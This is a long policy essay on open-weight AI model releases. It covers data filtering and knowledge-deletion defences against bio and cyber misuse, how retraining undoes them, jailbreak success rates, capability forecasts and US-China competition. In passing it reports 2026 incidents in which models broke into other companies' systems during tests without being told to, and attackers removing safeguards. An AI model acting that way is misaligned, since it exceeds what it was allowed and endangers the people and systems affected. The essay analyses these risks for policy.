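Removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and removed documents related to biological threats from some of the training text. They used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents, and in one version they then used a small AI model to choose which of these to discard. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The stricter version removed 8% to 9% of the documents, many of them harmless.

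The filtered models lost no measurable general knowledge, but on the harder of two sets of questions about biological threats they did no better than chance. When the researchers then trained them on text about the missing subject, the models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (fragments of text), more than ten times as long as models with the best protections that developers can add after training.

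This is the most encouraging result for open models so far, but filtering has several weaknesses. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage well. A second protection, which disrupts how a model processes a harmful topic, prevented this. None of the defences worked against retraining combined with supplied text. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, but this often made them better at answering the dangerous questions.

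The problem with supplied text may matter less than it seems, since a person who can find the right passage can also read it. But people with little training often need help understanding a passage or working out why an experiment failed. A model without the background knowledge might be bad at giving that help, and the multiple-choice questions in this experiment don't test this.

Retraining is also cheap for anyone who already has suitable text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would then cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle is getting the text. The fairly harmless collection they used cost over $200,000 to make, including its test questions. Filtering would therefore probably stop a lone amateur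 from restoring the knowledge, but it offers much less protection against an organised group with its own biologists.

Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering was about as cheap to undo in protein models, which are specialised tools that predict how proteins behave. Developers usually publish their weights. The researchers trained models of up to three billion parameters without any viral proteins. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses, especially the larger models, but remained about as good at everything else. Further training on the missing proteins restored the ability for about $80 in the largest model. The researchers already had the missing data, but some attackers would not.

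Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. Casper and colleagues think it works when a developer can remove a whole field of science. It has worked less well for narrow topics and for attitudes such as a willingness to be abusive, and the filtering OpenAI tried for gpt-oss had little effect. They consider it an open question whether filtering works for hacking, because a programmer needs much the same knowledge to fix a flaw as to exploit it. For loss of control, it is hard to see which documents a developer would remove, since the worry is about a model's behavior as well as its knowledge.

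### Training a model to resist

Filtering a subject out of the training text leaves a model ignorant of it but doesn't make the subject harder to learn later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to do both, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous topic. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text.

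They then measured how much medical text it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. In their largest model, with about a billion parameters, this took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after the combined method, about 20 times as many. The ratio was only about three in their smallest model, so the method may become more useful as models grow. A common technique for suppressing knowledge after training required only about 1.5 times as many tokens as filtering.

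Even after a twentyfold increase, recovery takes little text. The 2.09 million tokens come to about 0.01% of the text in the model's original training. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood far more text, but the two experiments measured recovery too differently for the figures to be compared. The extra protection also made the largest model slightly worse at biology that a developer would want to keep. If the same happens when the protection is applied to a dangerous part of virology, medical researchers may prefer a model without it.

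AE Studio, a software company, worked with Anthropic on a different approach. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small group of artificial neurons to every layer of a model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, most of the learning happens in the virology group. The developer can later delete that group, which removes most of the model's knowledge of virology.

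In one experiment, researchers did this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of computer code. Deleting a group worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and the reduced model resisted retraining about as well as a model trained on filtered text. These results held for virology in models of up to five billion parameters. When the researchers removed the subject labels from half the training text, their method isolated the sensitive knowledge better than filtering did. That could be useful, because nobody can label all the text that goes into a large model.

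The main attraction for open release is that one expensive training run produces several models. A developer could publish a version without virology knowledge and keep the full version for laboratories it has vetted. With filtering, it would have to train two models. Amodei mentioned this research in Anthropic's July statement as a promising way to make open models safer.

This method of deleting dangerous knowledge from a model is a long way from practical use. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, nobody has tried it on a frontier model, and the tests measured how well models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks. Larger models still knew more about the subject it removed than smaller ones did, even though they had lost a bigger share of their ability. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method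 to separate.

All these experiments used models far smaller than Kimi K3. A larger model may infer a missing fact from related material, or learn it from a few documents. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most frontier labs already use basic filtering, and it is extremely hard to remove an ability once a model has it. A developer that wants to publish weights safely therefore has to choose its protections before training begins. Filtering is best suited to biology, because the dangerous knowledge is comparatively specialised. There is less evidence on filtering out hacking knowledge. The AE Studio experiment included cybersecurity but did not test whether a model without that knowledge could still repair software.

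### Attack and defence in software

If safeguards can't keep a published model out of attackers' hands, the case for publishing it depends partly on how much it helps defenders. The July industry letter assumed that broad access helps them. Whether access helps depends on how quickly defenders can act on what they learn, which differs greatly between software and biology.

Software favours defenders in some important ways. They can examine their own code before anyone else sees it, and once they fix a flaw, they can give the fix to every user. When Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk as low in 2024, they assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. That assumption still held in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview and they found thousands of flaws. It held less well by the end of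 August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3.

But a defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, distribute it and get people to install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster and can help write fixes. Distributing and installing them still depends on overworked maintainers, companies that test updates before using them, and people who put off restarting their computers. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which is how GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on Firefox before users had the fixes.

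If, hypothetically, users take 30 days to install a fix and attackers need 20 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, users are exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days and users are no quicker, the exposure grows to 28 days. Finding more flaws can then make people less safe for a while, even though every fix improves the software.

Over several years, open models could still help defenders more than attackers when software is maintained. Small organisations that no developer would choose for early access could use them to check their systems, and programmers could find flaws before releasing their code. Defenders are worse off with old hospital equipment, cheap routers and industrial machines that nobody updates, because attackers can use a newly found flaw in them indefinitely.

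So it helps if defenders get a model well before the public does. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was better than nothing, but many organisations take longer than that to install an update.

### Attack and defence in biology

In biology, the closest thing to a software fix is a vaccine. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020 and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, which was exceptionally fast, but supplying most of the world took far longer. Even if AI could design a vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and vaccinate billions.

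Amodei, whose company sells closed models, uses this difference in speed to argue against the industry letter. His claim that an attack could be quick is less certain than his claim that defence would be slow. In the 2025 laboratory trial, few novices completed the core tasks with or without AI. He wants testing before release to settle the matter, but tests of a model can only help estimate how quickly an attacker could act, not how fast a factory will produce vaccines.

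However, the argument doesn't depend on the attack being quick. A group could spend two years preparing in secret, and defenders would still start responding only when people fell ill. Software companies face surprise attacks too, but they can often disconnect a system and restore it from a backup, which nobody can do for the victims of an epidemic.

Publishing weights also helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. Almost every organisation has to defend its own computers, so no developer could vet them all for access to a closed model. Far fewer people design vaccines or watch for outbreaks, and a developer could give many of them access. Some useful defences, such as checking DNA orders, stockpiling masks and monitoring sewage for viruses, hardly depend on who has the weights.

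Open models would still help some researchers, particularly in poorer countries whose laboratories a foreign company might overlook. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, in which case controls on materials and equipment could achieve more than controls on models. That is a good reason to have such controls, but a weaker reason to publish a model that might leave them as the only obstacle. On present evidence, the claim that openness favours defenders is plausible for well-maintained software but probably wrong for engineered epidemics.

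### How much safer closed models are

Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that a closed release is safe. Attackers can misuse a closed model, steal it or copy its abilities, so publishing weights adds less danger than it would if closed models were secure.

Misuse is the most common of these problems. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that skilled attackers could get past the safeguards on major models about half the time when they had ten attempts. The success rate had been falling slightly. Researchers have also removed safeguards from closed models through customer fine-tuning services. But an attacker who gets past a closed model's safeguards once may not get weeks of reliable help with a weapon, because the developer may notice and step in. With an open model, an attacker needs to remove the safeguards only once and can then work unobserved.

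Theft would eliminate most of that difference. As of December 2025, no theft of a leading closed model's weights had been publicly confirmed, though the most capable state hackers could probably get into many AI data centres. A stolen model could be more dangerous than any open one, because the best closed models are more capable. A state that stole one would have good reason to keep it secret, so fewer people would have it than if the developer had published it. But the stolen model could still leak. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and copies soon spread through file-sharing networks. Dangerous models could leak the same way if vetted researchers were allowed to download them.

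A competitor can distill a closed model without having its weights, and it need not copy the model's refusals along with its abilities. Amodei says that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but if he is right, a company that sells access to a closed model is also helping to create the open model that will later match it. In that case, the open release appears to add less danger, and the closed release before it deserves some of the blame.

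A copy of a model doesn't necessarily include all of its knowledge, though. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes work in which researchers suppressed a model's knowledge of a subject and then trained a new model on its outputs. The new model performed like one that had never seen the subject. A closed developer that removes dangerous knowledge from the model it sells to the public may therefore also keep that knowledge out of its competitors' copies.

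How much danger publication adds also depends on the attacker. A state that can steal or train a frontier model gains little from an open release. A person with no technical skill may gain little at first, because the largest models need expensive hardware and somebody has to remove the safeguards. Publication probably adds the most danger by helping groups between these extremes, such as a criminal gang or a well-funded terrorist organisation that could rent the hardware and retrain a model but could not break into Anthropic or OpenAI. Once such a group reposts an altered model, or a hosting company offers it cheaply, unskilled people can use it too.

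## The forecasts behind the policies and how they have held up

The danger a release adds depends partly on what AI can do in the following years, so every policy on open models contains a forecast. Some governments and committees wrote theirs down, while others only implied one by describing the models available at the time and planning several years ahead.

### Where the forecasts came from

In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee judged a catastrophe unlikely within three years. It considered it almost certain that no existential disaster would happen in that time and highly likely that none would happen within ten years. The committee put no numbers on these phrases, but British intelligence analysts use a standard scale on which "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%. On that scale, the ten-year forecast implies a 10% to 20% chance of an existential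 disaster by 2034. However, the same paragraph calls the chance "remote", which means 5% or less on the scale, so the committee was probably using the words loosely.

The committee based these forecasts on witness testimony rather than calculation. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about AI, said the models were only part of what a machine would need to overcome human resistance, because they could not yet make and carry out long-term plans. But he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this. The committee also cited surveys of people in the industry that gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035.

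The committee based its forecast about catastrophe on what most of its evidence suggested, citing Microsoft, Google and OpenAI alongside the science ministry and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The peers worried that AI companies might exaggerate the danger to win favourable rules, but they seem to have been less suspicious of the same companies' reassurances.

The French commission's forecast was mostly implicit. It judged the danger from existing models and then proposed five years of investment in new ones, thereby assuming that the new ones would be no more dangerous. NTIA instead forecast that dangerous abilities would appear in closed models early enough for the government to act before open models caught up.

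### A quiet three years

As of early December 2026, no publicly known attack or accident involving AI has come close to killing 1,000 people in Britain. Both of the Lords committee's three-year forecasts run until 2 February 2027, so they will very probably come true.

This is weaker support for the committee's judgement than it sounds. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in 2024 one forecaster put the chance of a catastrophe within three years at 2% and another put it at 20%. The first thought there was a 98% chance of no catastrophe, and the second thought there was an 80% chance. After three years without a catastrophe, someone who had trusted them equally should favour the first by only 55% to 45%. The ten-year forecast has more than seven years left to run.

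The committee also made some smaller predictions that are easier to check. It expected language models to make existing crimes easier before they created new kinds of risk. That fits most of what security specialists report about criminals, but not the 2026 incidents in which models broke into other companies' systems during tests without being told to. The committee also noted a government assessment that AI was unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025. This was narrowly right, since AI did most of the work in the spying campaign that Anthropic reported late that year.

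### How fast abilities have grown

The Lords committee said that far better models were possible within three years, and that increasingly capable open models would very probably spread. It was right about both. It was not very worried about the following decade, partly because of Russell's point about planning, but the evidence on planning has since changed a great deal.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI, measures the length of the tasks that a model can finish by itself. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

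The Lords committee stated that dangerous autonomous agents did not yet exist, citing a 2023 paper led by Megan Kinniment. She later led the measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase them tenfold in a year.

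AISI found progress in the same direction in its own tests, which stop at October 2025. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour, and by mid-2025 they did so more than 40% of the time. The length of hacking task they could complete alone grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour, doubling at least every eight months. AISI warned readers not to treat its trends as a forecast. A reader who did so would have expected the length of these hacking tasks to grow nearly threefold in a year, far more slowly than METR's latest rate, though the two sets of tasks differ.

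Statisticians have questioned what a time horizon means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their level. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analyst treated uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

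It is also unclear how far the results apply to ordinary work. METR tried some tasks that need judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that its staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own office, none met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

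Naam (2026) makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared time horizons estimated from METR's measurements with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies, at an 80% success rate. The METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam discusses the possibility that some of the companies' tasks were impossible for anyone, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

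These doubts matter less for cyberattack than for most kinds of work, because AI has improved most at tasks whose results can be checked, such as breaking into a computer system. The time-horizon trend is a poor guide to the danger in biology, where success depends on slow and messy laboratory work. The French commission's implicit forecast has proved wrong, because abilities relevant to misuse have grown quickly, although the catastrophe that the commission doubted has not happened.

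### Rival views of the next few years

The most alarming forecasts now in use concern AI that speeds up AI research. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the plausible range was 1.3 to three times as fast. METR thought AI was responsible for most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

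OpenAI has published one relevant measure, which is how well 13 of its models predict text from its own code after pretraining alone. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The data cover only one company and one kind of text, and better prediction does not translate directly into better research.

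The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its dates within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's figures below 4%. They revised their views quickly, but the miss is also a reason to expect the new dates to move.

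Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says the findings should greatly shorten estimates of when AI will automate AI research. He is more cautious about whether progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. More researchers, whether human or AI, would still need computing power for their experiments, and a shortage of it could slow them later even if it has not done so yet.

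Other researchers expect institutions to limit how quickly AI changes society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI could transform society as electricity and the internet did, without becoming an uncontrollable superintelligence. They have since founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani based on a similar view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will take much longer to change. For example, a drug that AI designs in a day still has to go through clinical trials. They also doubt that progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to open-ended research, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in their first tests.

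For open models, it matters whether institutions slow attackers as much as they slow everyone else. Papadatos's contrast between a ransomware gang and a hospital suggests that they don't. Laboratory work would slow a biological attack, though not for institutional reasons. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they do not conclude that governments can relax. They want society to become more resilient because they think it can't rely on keeping models from spreading.

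Progress on tests has also surprised people who study it professionally. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after a new model had scored about 12 hours, she thought her forecast was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours. That is close to her original forecast, but METR had changed the tasks in between, so it is hard to say whether the forecast or her correction was more accurate.

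### What surveys of experts add

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast was a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The results came out in January 2024, a few weeks before the Lords committee quoted a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

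These answers depended heavily on wording. When the surveyors asked about machines doing every occupation instead of every task, the forecast date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116. Since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, many respondents cannot have had a settled view.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, had AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, debate for months. At the end, the typical specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the typical superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both groups also forecast whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists gave this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%, and AI reached it in July 2025. The superforecasters' records are therefore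 a weaker reason to trust their lower estimate of extinction risk, though the Olympiad result doesn't show that estimate is wrong.

The institute's 2025 study of biological risk is more useful for policy. The typical expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had done so by early 2025. Forecasters made the opposite error about the Active Site laboratory trial, where models helped novices much less than forecast.

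*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, was published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026. It examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might lead to a first major terrorist attack using AI. It ends with two invented scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how such a cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen. Specific predictions are more useful to officials than a single probability of doom, because they identify decisions that someone could change. But these predictions can be scored only after the first attack.

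### Acting before the evidence is in

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early on thin evidence may impose useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for strong evidence, AI may cause harm first. The dilemma is worse for open models because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

The precautionary principle, which the French volunteers wanted their commission to apply, is one way to set policy when forecasts are uncertain. France put a version in its constitution in 2005, though only for the environment. It requires the authorities to assess risks of serious and irreversible harm and take provisional, proportionate measures before the science is certain.

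Critics of the principle reply that it could also be used to argue against withholding a model, since that might leave defenders without a tool they need or leave AI in the hands of a few companies. The principle is therefore most helpful when one mistake is easier to correct than the other. A government that delays a release unnecessarily can allow it three months later, and most of the benefits will still arrive. This favours short delays much more than permanent bans, because a ban could entrench a few companies, which would also be hard to reverse.

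Narayanan and Kapoor think policy arguments should not rely on estimates of existential risk at all. In their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they observe that people can estimate a risk from past cases, as insurers do, or from a tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI and no tested theory of it, so the estimates are only personal judgements. Nobody can check how good the forecasters are, because that would take a long record of similar predictions about rare disasters. They add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and an estimate that other experts dispute by a factor of a hundred is not such a reason. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

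They are right that no official should treat 3% or 0.38% as a measurement, but a government that ignores the risk is also judging its size, without stating an estimate. The objection is weaker for misuse than for extinction, because there are past cases of groups that sought biological weapons, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s, and researchers can test separate steps, such as whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory. The resulting estimates are still rough, but they are based on more than personal judgement.

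### When a delay pays for itself

A government can also turn the question round and ask how likely a disaster would have to be for a delay to be worth its cost. Suppose that a developer wants to publish a model and the government considers holding it back for some months while testers examine it and others improve their defences. The delay pays for itself when the probability of disaster is higher than

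p = (B × m) / (r × L)

Here p is the probability that publishing the model now would lead to a disaster that would not otherwise happen, and L is the loss if that disaster happens. B is the benefit lost in each month of delay, m is the number of months, and r is the share of the risk that the delay removes.

All the inputs in this example are invented. The model is worth $100 million a month more than the alternatives people already have, and the delay lasts three months, so it costs $300 million. It removes a tenth of the risk. The disaster is an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and counting each death as a loss of $10 million gives a total of $1 trillion. The delay then pays for itself if p is above 0.3%, or about 1 in 330. Changing one input at a time gives very different answers:

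| Change to the example (invented figures) | Probability above which the delay pays |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| Model worth $10 million a month | 0.03% |
| Model worth $1 billion a month | 3% |
| Delay removes half the risk | 0.06% |
| Delay removes a hundredth of the risk | 3% |
| Disaster kills 1,000 people | 30% |
| Disaster kills 10 million people | 0.003% |

Changing two inputs together moves the threshold further. With a model worth $1 billion a month and a delay that removes 1% of the risk, the threshold is 30%. With a model worth $10 million a month and a delay that removes half the risk, it is 0.006%, or 5,000 times lower. For an incident that only just meets California's definition of a catastrophe, with about 50 deaths, the delay in the original example would not be worthwhile even if the disaster were certain.

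The biosecurity experts' estimates are a rough guide to p. The experts thought AI at the level of leading virologists would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic this size. That estimate covers AI in general, so a single release would have to account for a quarter of one year's increase for p to reach 0.3%. This is conceivable for the first open model with a new ability in biology, but much less so for the tenth with the same ability.

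The example supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because a government could get almost any answer by choosing convenient inputs. But it also shows that the size of the disaster matters at least as much as its probability. The share of the risk that a delay removes matters too, and governments can influence it. Three months may remove a good deal of risk if testers find a problem and somebody fixes it, or if DNA suppliers start screening their orders, but almost none if nobody uses the time or another developer publishes an equally capable model the following week.

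Governments can rely less on dated forecasts by deciding in advance what they will do when a model reaches a given level of ability. Such a rule works whether models reach that level in 2027 or 2040, and has little downside if they never do. But someone has to notice in time that a model has reached it, and METR has found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as models improve.

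## Whether restricting open models would hand the field to China

Delaying a release removes almost no risk if a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable model the following week. Opponents of restrictions, including David Sacks, have built a wider argument about competition on this problem. Put in steps, it goes like this:

1. Chinese companies publish open models that are nearly as good as the best closed ones.
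2. Developers around the world build on these models because they are cheap and easy to adapt.
3. If Western governments restrict their own open models, more developers will choose Chinese ones, and Western countries will lose customers and influence over technical standards.
4. The danger will remain, because attackers can download Chinese models too.

On this view, domestic restrictions have major drawbacks and protect nobody. Tests of Kimi K3 and its successors support the claim about quality, at least to within several months. The other claims are less certain, and the argument depends on China continuing to allow its companies to publish their best models.

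### How widely developers use Chinese models

The best evidence on adoption comes from *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), by an analyst at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission's staff counted downloads from Hugging Face between 8 November and 8 December 2025 and found that seven of the ten most downloaded models were Chinese. Developers had also uploaded more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, more than for any Western family. By another project's count, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in August 2025.

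Price explains much of this. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost about $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about $4.81, although both scored the same on a widely used index of ability. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service because it is cheap and good enough. Luong also cites an investor's rough estimate that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models, which seems very high.

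Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Automated systems may download the same file repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. The most downloaded model in the commission's count was a small one, with about seven billion parameters, that ByteDance had adapted from Qwen to write captions for videos. Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters.

People worried about catastrophe don't want to restrict captioning models, and both Amodei's proposal and the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI would exempt such models from the full tests. Most of the adoption Luong describes could continue under such rules. Western developers would lose business only where customers needed a model near the frontier and the tests delayed or stopped its release.

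Luong worries more broadly that each new user of a Chinese model may improve or adapt it, which attracts more users. Chinese factories also use small models, collect data from their machines and build better models with it. In one Guangdong factory, AI trained on camera images improved inspections and cut the rate of equipment repairs by 20%. If Luong is right, China could gain a lasting industrial advantage without ever having the best model. But Chinese factories would generate that data whether or not Washington tested American open models, so this advantage is a poor reason to oppose testing.

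The claim about influence has some support from China. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, quote the legal scholar Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that accept Chinese models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". This is still an ambition, and download counts can't show whether it is succeeding, because a company can build a chatbot on Qwen without adopting Chinese law.

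### Whether American open models would take their place

Chinese models became popular while American developers were free to publish almost anything. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule requiring export licences for the weights of advanced closed models. The rule did not cover published weights, and the Trump administration withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. American labs kept their best models closed for commercial reasons. Luong's figures from Epoch AI show that the United States has always had more closed models than open ones, while in China open models have outnumbered closed ones since 2023.

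A promise not to restrict open models would probably not produce many American rivals to Kimi. Somebody would have to pay for them, which is why Hedlin proposes subsidies and the Manhattan Institute proposes a bargain over antitrust law. If good American open models did exist, many Western customers would probably prefer them because they distrust Chinese developers. Li Zixuan of Z.ai told an interviewer that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API", meaning its online service.

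Replacing Chinese models with American ones would reduce dependence on China, but it would do much less to prevent misuse. An attacker could still download the Chinese models, and would have the American ones as an alternative. The American models might have better safeguards, but people can remove those.

American weights also help Chinese developers. DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama 3 and others on Qwen, and Luong notes that Chinese developers have fine-tuned many Western open models. Chinese open models help American developers too. DeepSeek popularised large open models that save computing power by activating only the most relevant part of their network for each piece of text. This design is now standard at the leading labs.

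The competition argument is therefore much stronger for publishing some American models than others. An American lab can win customers with an open model about as good as Kimi, and Chinese labs wouldn't learn very much from it. But if an American lab published the weights of a model several months ahead of anything in China, every Chinese lab could study it and train on it the same day. Someone who mainly cares about the American lead should want that model to stay closed, even if they think the risk of catastrophe is negligible.

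### Chips and distillation

American firms have far more computing power than Chinese firms. Luong reports that four American technology giants spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies, though another estimate put Chinese spending as high as $98 billion. The largest American training run in Luong's comparison, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much computing as the run for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. He also said it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

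Tests of finished models put the gap at months, so Chinese developers are evidently getting a lot out of their chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms and model designs now matter alongside computing power, and that American chip export controls limited Chinese companies' resources but did not stop DeepSeek. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours tough controls, argues that well-run controls "delay and degrade" China's ability to train frontier models and give the United States time to spread its own.

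These claims are compatible, because chip controls can slow a country down without stopping it. Nobody knows how good Kimi K3 would have been if Moonshot could have bought as many Nvidia chips as it wanted. The controls may have made Chinese models less capable, but they may also have led Chinese labs to release more of them openly, since publishing the weights lets companies with more chips run the models. Cheung and Wang add that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model once its weights are public.

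In the quarrel over Kimi K3, Washington accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and threatened sanctions. China's commerce ministry replied in a statement, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said the accusation lacked "any actual evidence" and ignored how soon Chinese models appeared after American ones. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that large American firms considered the technique normal.

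CSET points out that the ministry denied distillation while arguing that everybody does it. The claims don't strictly contradict each other, but the second would be a convenient fallback if the first proved false. The point about timing is also weak, because although a short interval makes it less likely that a company built a whole model from another's outputs, a developer can use such outputs late in training to improve an existing model.

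The American case isn't settled either. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* in late July that the administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese companies. By mid-October, it had not blacklisted any over distillation. Officials may have been unable to confirm the theft, or they may not have wanted to spoil the September summit between Trump and Xi.

It is hard to maintain both that Chinese labs only copy American models and that they will take over the field as soon as American developers pause for a test. If Chinese labs depend heavily on distillation, they will struggle to get ahead of the models they copy, and Washington could slow them by protecting closed models better. If they don't, restrictions on American models would make less difference to how fast China progresses.

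### Whether China will keep publishing

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the many people who took this as a promise to keep publishing open models read too much into one line. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before modern language models existed. Xi went on to call for secure and controllable AI, and ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Chinese law commits the state equally to development and security, without specifying which takes priority when they conflict.

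Beijing had already begun to discuss restrictions. Reuters reported in early July that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to talk about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, the options went as far as barring public release. Cheung and Wang report that officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences.

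Chinese legal scholars have proposed restrictions on open models that would be familiar to Western safety researchers. At a court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers of regulation. Developers would register basic open models with the government, frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and the most sensitive technology would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the publication of any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems.

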